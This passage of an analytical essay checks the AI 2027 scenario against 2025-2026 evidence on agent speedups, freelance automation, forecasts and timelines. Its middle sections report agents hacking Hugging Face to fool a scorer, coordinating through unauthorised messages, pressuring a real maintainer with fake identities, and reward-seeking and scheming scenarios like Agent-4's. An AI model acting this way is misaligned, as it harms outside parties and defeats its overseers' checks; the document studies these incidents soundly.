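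Leaving a few jobs out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, cutting the total from 100 hours to 78. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 5% instead of 22%.

Agents also made it less clear how to measure the time a job takes, because a developer can do something else while an agent runs. If the agent runs for an hour and the developer spends five minutes giving instructions and checking the result, the job took an hour of the agent's time but five minutes of the developer's. Some developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each job had taken.

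People also choose different work when they have an agent. A researcher might have one build an interactive display of some data in ten minutes, when doing it by hand would have taken a day. That saves a day only if the researcher would have built the display anyway. For this reason, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, it asked how much more value they were creating with AI rather than how much faster they worked. Value may be the better measure, but the answers are still the kind of self-report that the first trial showed to be unreliable.

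METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, but that the trial's method can no longer measure by how much. So the 19% slowdown no longer described coding agents by early 2026. This finding can't be used to test AI 2027's multiplier of 1.5 for Agent-1, which covers a whole company's research and not just its programming.

### Agents on freelance projects

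Programming is one of the things agents do best, so judging them by it overstates their usefulness. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of work in *Remote Labor Index* by giving agents complete projects that freelancers had already been paid to do. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 240 projects, with a median of 11.5 hours' work and a median price of $200.

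Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. ChatGPT agent's rate was 1.25%, or about three projects in 240. OpenAI had reported that the same agent matched or beat people about half the time on its own test of knowledge work. The tasks in OpenAI's test, such as competitive analyses and loan repayment schedules, mostly involved documents and spreadsheets, whereas many of the freelance projects needed a good drawing, video or 3D model. How well an agent compares with professionals can therefore depend heavily on which professionals' work is tested.

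About eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Fable 5's first score, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers had finished. Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining projects.

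Some of the increase came from better test conditions. The early agents could spend up to $30 on a project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and the other new models $50. The new models also ran in stronger scaffolds, in which a second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. A company would use such help too, so the higher scores are realistic, but they overstate how much the models themselves improved. The scores predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better.

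A client would notice most of the failures at once. Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 46% of the failed projects it analysed and missing or unfinished work in 36%. Some failures were less obvious. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture.

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge was accurate on the older models but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when people had passed 6.25%. To catch the bathroom trick, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which agents still do poorly. A model trained on this judge's scores could have received a high score for the fake picture. That is a problem for the training method in AI 2027, which requires models to judge open-ended work well by early 2027.

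The test behind the 15.8% automation rate leaves out work that involves talking to clients, and each project comes with a brief and all the necessary files, so the rate doesn't mean that AI can do 15.8% of remote jobs. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even high scores on tests like this wouldn't show that AI could do a whole profession's work, because the tasks are too self-contained.

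### How the forecasters graded AI 2027

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 by estimating a "pace of progress" for each measurable one. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, after about two months. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six, which suggests a pace of roughly a third, though AI Futures Project calculated 44%.

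The overall figure was about 65%, but it depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged within each category first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Without that step, the mean of the 15 predictions was 75% and the median was 84%.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding test SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
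| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annual revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Two different curves | 1.04 times the pace of one, 0.66 times the other |
| AI's effect on the speed of AI research | Rising multiplier | 17% of the predicted pace |

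The time horizon has two grades because the graph the forecasters originally published contained an error. Progress kept up with a typical run of their model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but it was well behind the curve in the published graph.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explained, in replies to comments on a post at Second Thoughts, that most of the shortfall behind the 17% came from a revised estimate of the starting point. The 17% looks like the most damaging result because faster AI research drives the whole story. As an example with invented numbers, suppose they had thought that AI was making research 20% faster in April 2025 and would make it 38% faster by early 2026. Later they decide that the true figures were 5% and 23%. The increase is 18 percentage points, as predicted, but the rise from the old starting point of 20% to 23% is only three points, or 17% of the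 predicted increase. Research could therefore be speeding up as predicted and still get a very low grade.

The explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the forecast, because if AI helped less in 2025 than the forecasters thought, it has further to go before it can do the research alone. Both versions of the figure are also educated guesses, which outsiders can't check as they could a company's revenue.

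In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, using 75% as a single figure. This doesn't show that AI progress sped up by that much, because they also changed the list of predictions they graded. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, one of which had scored badly, and the late-2025 computing predictions. They also graded the effect on research separately for public and internal models.

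They thought their description of early 2026, when coding becomes largely automated, was very accurate. Their description of mid-2026, in which China brings its AI companies together in a national project, was less accurate. As far as they could tell, this had not happened. Their largest error was about how much the American public would worry about AI, although they suspected they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

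A more basic objection, from a commenter at Second Thoughts, is that AI 2027 tells two stories. Progress continues much as before until early 2027, and then AI quickly takes over most office work. Getting the first part right doesn't show that the second will follow. The grades so far cover only predictions for 2025 and the first half of 2026, which the forecasters based largely on existing trends. These grades are good evidence that the trends continued, but much weaker evidence about whether research will speed up 50-fold.

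### How other forecasters did

AI Futures Project's mistakes look small compared with those of most other forecasters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Most respondents had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

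| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
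| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were fairly good at predicting test scores and much worse at predicting outcomes outside the tests. Revenue was almost double their forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts is little evidence of who is right about the longer term.

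The OSWorld result also shows that benchmark scores are a poor measure of how much people use agents. By the end of 2025 the best agent scored slightly higher than the skilled non-expert in AI 2027's comparison, yet general assistants still had few regular users.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared a wider group of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

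Todd made his own forecasts in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel he joined. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected the 80% time horizon to be three hours at the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April.

He calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, but his main evidence is the 70–90% figure, which comes from the forecast's own writers. Revenue is a more independent check. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year.

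Kokotajlo argues that revenue is good evidence of what AI can do, because customers pay for results. Second Thoughts replied that AI revenue was enormous for such a young technology but small for models as capable as the benchmarks suggested. Both can be true if customers find agents useful for part of their work and still need people for the rest.

### Two programs that agents largely rewrote

The clearest examples of agents doing very long jobs come from programmers who moved existing software into another programming language. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from Zig to Rust. Claude converted about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

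*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or at most 15 cents a line, excluding salaries. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

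Both projects are far longer than the jobs in METR's trial. They were possible largely because the old programs already showed what the new ones should do, so an agent could run both versions and compare the results. People could also divide the work into thousands of pieces, each with a clear right answer. Managers in AI 2027 get a day's work out of Agent-1 in the same way, but these projects produced months or years of work. A new product has no old version to compare it with, and someone would first have to decide what it should do.

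Lines of code are also a poor measure of achievement. Becker and colleagues avoided them in their trial because AI can write longer code that does the same thing. People are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned, so these two cases show what agents could do in 2026 but not how often they succeeded.

### Who uses agents, and how freely

AI Futures Project expected people to let agents make small purchases without asking once the agents proved reliable. Programmers have similarly let agents make edits and run commands without asking. Anthropic's usage study found that experienced users of Claude Code choose full automatic approval about twice as often as newcomers. This may be partly because people who dislike leaving an agent alone give up early, which would raise the figure for experienced users even if nobody changed their habits.

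Outside programming, AI use is broad but often shallow. Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

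These surveys count any use of AI, from occasionally asking a chatbot to rewrite an email to managing a dozen agents, so the share using agents must be smaller. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, still more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits these figures well. Companies can buy the same models that rewrote Bun, but most have not yet reorganised their work around them.

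In AI 2027's late-2026 entry, "AI Takes Some Jobs", junior programmers struggle to find work while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. Overall employment showed little sign of such a change. Todd found no large effect on jobs or economic output by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had expected. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, Guy Berger (2026) found that data on the American job market looked stronger than two or three months earlier, though not quite as good as in September.

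Remote job postings in the United States rose 33% in the third quarter of 2026, the third straight quarter of growth, Scripps News reported in *Remote jobs are booming again. Here's where the openings are* (2026). Under the scenario, remote work should be among the first to suffer, because an agent can do it without a body. Most of the openings were for experienced workers, which is what we would expect under the scenario if agents were replacing beginners, but employers also prefer experience for reasons unrelated to AI. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing beginners' prospects in jobs that agents can do with their prospects in jobs that agents can't.

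The timing also makes this a weak test. If the world has moved at 75% of the scenario's pace since April 2025, it would reach the scenario's October 2026 only in April 2027. A healthy job market at the end of 2026 would therefore fit both AI 2027 running late and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions will take decades to change.

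## 2026: agents that acted outside their instructions

During 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers and tried to deceive strangers, though nobody had asked them to. This doesn't by itself show that the agents had aims of their own, meaning aims that neither the user nor the developer set. An agent told to pass a test may cheat because it is trying to pass. The clearest sign that an agent has an aim of its own is behaviour that continues when it no longer helps with the task.

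### How AI 2027 gets from training to goals

AI 2027 starts with a model that has only learned to predict text. It can imitate any kind of author and has no fixed character. Further training gives it the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and AI Futures Project supposes that this works. Problems begin when OpenBrain trains the model on long, difficult tasks, because that training rewards results and the assistant's principles sometimes get in the way of achieving them.

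If an agent scores higher when it leaves a failed experiment out of its report, training might loosen its definition of honesty until omissions no longer count as lying, or might make honesty matter less to it than finishing the job. Useful habits can also become goals. At first, an agent may gather information or computing power because it has reasoned that this will help it assist people. That reasoning takes time, so training gradually removes it and keeps the habit, and the agent then gathers resources whether or not anyone benefits.

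In the story, Agent-2's aims mostly match what OpenBrain intended, although it flatters people and repeats the company line. Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain, which isn't always what is good, but it isn't plotting and gives little thought to its long-term goals. Agent-4, which gets much more training on difficult tasks, understands that its aims differ from OpenBrain's and works against the company. Roughly, it wants to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. A single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being shut down, but the collective of copies protects itself, much as a company tries to survive as its employees come and go.

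The forecasters were far from sure about this. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, sets out six possibilities for the goals of an AI at Agent-3's level. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated the chance that each kind of goal would be prominent. Their estimates can add up to more than 100% because an AI could have several kinds of goal.

| What the AI would pursue | Reason to expect it | Reason to doubt it | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
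|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's written rules | Training scores behaviour against them | Training may reward only the appearance of following them | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers meant | Models understand human intentions | Understanding an intention doesn't mean adopting it | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | Some rules are easier to train than others | An AI with the wrong aims might not think in terms of the rules at all | 70% | 40% | 50% |
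| Reward, or a high score | Trying to score well may be what training reinforces most | People learn from rewards too, but few are obsessed with them | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went with high scores in training | Many such goals would have earned high scores | The intended goals would have earned them too | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | Most possible goals are in this group, including ideas from fiction about AI | It is hard to say why training would produce any particular one | 50% | 90% | 50% |

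They disagreed most about reward, which Kokotajlo gave 50% and Larsen 5%. All three thought it at least 80% likely that the AI would have different goals in different circumstances. For example, it might obey completely explicit rules and otherwise do whatever scores best.

Good behaviour in training can't show which of these goals an AI has. Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which a small neural network learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers moved it elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had earned the same score in training, so researchers could tell which one the network had learned only by using a maze where the two led to different places.

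### Experiments that separate the grader from the user

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research studied versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

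For example, researchers could teach a model that graders prefer long reports and users prefer short ones. If it then writes long reports, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may just tend to write at length. Researchers could tell which by teaching another copy the opposite, because a model trying to please the grader would then write short reports.

The result suggests that reinforcement learning can push a model towards pleasing its grader. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because those also get safety training and o3 was more than a year old by then. Siding with a grader is also a narrower aim than any of Agent-4's. A model could try hard to raise its score without trying to affect what happens after the task ends.

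More varied training may make reward-seeking more common, even with the same amount of computing power. A model practices a widely useful strategy in many environments, while a trick that suits only one is rarely useful.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why variety might matter. Suppose a company can run a million training attempts. If it divides them evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can help in 100,000 attempts. With a thousand kinds, it can help in only 1,000. Working out how a task will be scored could help in all million attempts in either case, so its advantage over the narrow trick grows a hundredfold.

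Varied training can encourage reward-seeking, which is a problem for companies that want general agents, because such agents need that variety. But doing what the user meant also works across all tasks, provided the graders can recognise it. Variety therefore encourages reward-seeking most where graders make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises from a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code, and was told in its instructions that it would fail if it used another method. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards its customers' agents have, to measure how well the models could hack.

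*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

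The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden code for any exercise, but after reading a paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they had.

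The investigators had an AI list every motive that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, in solutions or other agents' records in 89, in shared equipment or passwords in 66, and in helping other agents in 21. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they warn that the AI sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

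Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, so that the rest of the group could learn about the scorer. Many of them thought they had little to lose, because they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the code too early. Other agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and called this altruistic.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a person, but no agent alerted anyone. A few agents refused to take part. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of some private data, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would manipulate a real person.

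OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to patterns of cheating for reward, persistence at apparently impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

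OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes an exercise from the research model's training in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. This kind of cheating became more common as training continued. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

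### Agents on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute had a smaller incident that month while running one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. The institute reported that in ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos tried to add malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the maintainer refused the code and the institute found no resulting harm.

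The researchers had deliberately given the agents internet access and hadn't told them not to use it. In August, they still weren't sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The test conditions also differed from the conditions in which customers use Mythos, according to iTnews. The incident therefore doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary work. Anthropic also planned to assess the test records.

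Anthropic had also found four cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude was wrongly told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in the first three cases the company disclosed.

Anthropic then searched a large set of records for other cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

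### Persistence, confusion or a goal of its own

An agent that has learned to finish tasks may treat a restriction as part of the problem to solve. Such excessive persistence helps explain how the Hugging Face attack started, since most of the exercises the agents discussed were ones no model had solved, and agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. A reader of Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, suggested that the whole incident might be a system "trying very hard to complete the task".

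Persistence doesn't explain all of the evidence. The agents' instructions told them to use a particular weakness, and they put enormous effort into hiding that they hadn't. They were pursuing a passing score rather than the task they had been given. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just...*, similarly objects to the idea that they obeyed instructions too hard, and cites the reward-seeking experiments as a precedent. It accepts that those experiments don't prove what caused the attack. Persistence doesn't fully explain the AISI incident either. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some cases the agent went straight to the harmful method, even though it had instructions for the intended one.

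Confusion is a good explanation for the four cases in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation. The role of confusion in the AISI incident is less clear, because in August the researchers didn't know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The Hugging Face agents knew they were attacking a real company, but some seem to have been confused about who could authorise them to do it. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission.

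The role of imitation is harder to judge. Kokotajlo's supplement mentions an early result in which models trained on documents about reward hacking became more likely to reward hack. The Hugging Face agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective" and talked about sacrifice, as machines in science fiction might. They also copied one another, and some cited the others' attacks as a reason to join in. But we can't tell from the borrowed language whether the agents would have acted differently without it.

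The best evidence for unassigned aims is that agents helped one another. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own exercises and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. OpenAI had not set that aim, although it grew out of one that OpenAI had set, and it seems to have depended heavily on the circumstances. When OpenAI repeated the exercises with the instructions and scaffold its customers use, it found that the agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. A fixed goal of the model's own probably wouldn't disappear so easily, unless the model had different goals in different circumstances or had recognised that it was more likely to be caught.

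Further experiments could separate these explanations by changing one part of the situation at a time:

| Change | An agent that is too persistent | An agent that is confused | An agent with an aim of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give full credit for reporting that a task is impossible | Usually stops | May carry on | Carries on if the aim requires it |
| Make clear that the target is real and off limits | May carry on if it sees no other way to finish | Stops | Carries on, perhaps more discreetly |
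| Offer access that is useless for the task | Ignores it | Takes it if it misunderstands the task | Takes it if it serves the aim |
| Assign an unrelated task | Misbehaves only when it gets stuck | Misbehaves only if it misunderstands again | Pursues the same aim again |

OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken. Persistence would look like a more important cause of the break-ins if this training ended them, and a less important one if agents stopped safely on broken tasks but still collected passwords during ordinary ones.

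The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace misbehaviour to the reinforcement learning runs that produced it. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' records but couldn't run new tests on the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

### Closer to Agent-3 than to Agent-4

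The Hugging Face agents resemble Agent-3 in caring about what would look good to whatever judged their work. They also organised themselves earlier than agents do in AI 2027, where large organisations of Agent-2 copies still don't work very well in early 2027. In July 2026, hundreds of real agents divided up the work, followed coordinators and passed their notes to others before their own runs ended. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results alone. But the agents also got in each other's way, and all that work did nothing for their scores.

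Individual agents were also willing to give up their own runs for the group, much like Agent-4's copies, which protect the collective rather than themselves. But Agent-4's long-term plan is to keep doing good work so that OpenBrain will trust it to design its successor, and it has no reason to break out of its data centre. The real agents caused an outage, set off alarms and attacked another company over a test score. Most of their deception was aimed at an automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they tried to hide from people.

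Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks this could change quickly. Speaking for herself, she wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worries that another jump as large in the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and bring later models into it. She acknowledges that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they could have been if they were worried about human investigators.

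OpenAI's response also differed from OpenBrain's. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't realize how important this was. After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's agents had written in readable text that they were cheating, while OpenBrain's leaders have only circumstantial evidence against Agent-4.

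## 2025–2026: AI agents doing AI research, and the moving forecast dates

How soon a company might have to deal with something like Agent-4 depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. Forecasters treat this speedup as the decisive step because AI research is the one kind of work in which an agent can produce a better agent. An agent that finds a better way to train models helps to produce a successor, which may find the next improvement sooner.

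Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the extreme case a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems that can do all of AI development would create dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. This requires AI to get better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose each generation does research twice as fast as the last, but the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work. If the first generation takes 12 months, the next two take 9 and 6.75, and the total stays under four years however many follow. If each improvement took three times as much work as the last, the next two generations would take 18 and 27 months, and progress would slow.

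Forethought examined two obstacles, the computing power needed to run experiments and the months it can take to train a new model. It found plausible ways around both, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. But these gains save time only if companies use them to train models faster, and so far companies have also used them to train larger models.

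### How AI 2027 dated the superhuman coder

AI Futures Project's scenario has the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, just before AI research speeds up sharply. One of the group's two forecasting methods extended METR's time-horizon trend. The forecasters estimated the length of task an AI would have to complete reliably to count as a superhuman coder, and when the trend would reach that length. They then added time because METR's tasks are tidier than a company's real work and a superhuman coder also has to be fast and cheap.

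The other method started from RE-Bench, the set of machine learning problems in Epoch AI's survey. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human scores, then added time for each difference between those problems and real work, such as larger codebases and slower feedback.

Most of the disagreement was about the shape of the time-horizon curve. If AIs start with a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 and a superhuman coder needs one of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the horizon has to double 13 times. At 4.5 months per doubling, that would take until early 2030. The forecasters thought it about as likely that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, which would move the date up to early 2028. They reasoned that going from one-year to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

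### titotal's objections to the curves

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of these models. One objection was that the accelerating curve almost guarantees an early date. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, then even an unlimited number of doublings takes only

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T.

With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve and hardly at all on its main piece of data, the starting horizon. If the AIs of March 2025 had been a thousand times worse, with a horizon of about one second, they would have needed ten more doublings. That adds 45 months on the ordinary exponential curve, but only about seven on the accelerating curve.

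titotal also objected that the forecasters had counted acceleration twice. Besides the accelerating curve, every run of the model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. When titotal ran the curves backwards, they fitted the past data badly. And the graph that the forecasters had shared to explain their reasoning did not come from their model.

Lifland accepted the point about the graph, and the forecasters replaced it with curves from the model. They still thought that horizons would probably grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that can do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks. This is a reasonable argument that the curve must eventually bend upwards, but it doesn't give a date. The forecasters' personal estimates were later than the model's. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median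 was December 2028, but he put his own at 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

### A more cautious forecast from the same models

The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed to the original timelines and adapted the same models, but its median for the superhuman coder was 2032. In the company's *AI 2027 Update*, one of its forecasters attributes this date to research bottlenecks, commercial incentives that would draw AI companies towards other work, and government intervention.

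A year later, that forecaster found many details of the scenario "scarily close" to events. In AI 2027, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, an ability that was a by-product of general improvement. Anthropic limited access to about 40 organisations. Other parallels were looser. In the scenario, the government pushes out individual employees who care about AI safety, whereas the Pentagon tried to blacklist the whole of Anthropic, and a judge blocked it. FutureSearch saw little sign of action by China, which plays a major part in the scenario.

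FutureSearch moved its median by only one year, from 2032 to 2031, despite the striking list of parallels. The small change makes sense because most of the parallels concern hacking, secrecy and politics, and none shows how quickly AI will learn to do all of a company's programming.

### The dates move later, then earlier

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its old forecasting model with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model forecasts when there will be an automated coder, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. This was the part of the old model that titotal thought counted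 acceleration twice.

The forecasters also estimated dates by comparing the pace of events with the scenario's. In February 2026, AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the advance from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It expected the real dates to be later because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

Progress then sped up. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The update adopted METR's enlarged task suite and added data from new models. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

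At the old doubling rate, an 80% horizon of three hours would take 60 months to reach three working years. Of the last two changes, the faster doubling alone would shorten that by about 16 months, and the lower requirement alone would shorten it by nine. So a substantial part of the revision came from one forecaster's impression of one model.

By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in time horizons, because nobody knew what length corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite length did. They gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If u is the uplift, the simple version of the method assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals until u reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the level required at 20. On those figures u − 1 has to grow from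 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The predicted date depends heavily on the uplift in August 2026, which nobody had measured well. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, based on METR's second trial with programmers. With that figure, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030. Kokotajlo noticed that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave him about the same date, and took this as some reason for confidence. He had guessed the inputs to all three, though the forecasters said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

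The medians are hard to compare because the forecasters changed the milestone as well as the date:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Not stated |
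| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone to reach than an automated coder. Roughly, a company that had one would rather lose all its human researchers than replace the AI with the best human team. Besides doing all the programming, the AI has to choose research directions, design experiments and interpret the results. The change between April and November 2026 was therefore larger than the dates alone suggest.

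### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

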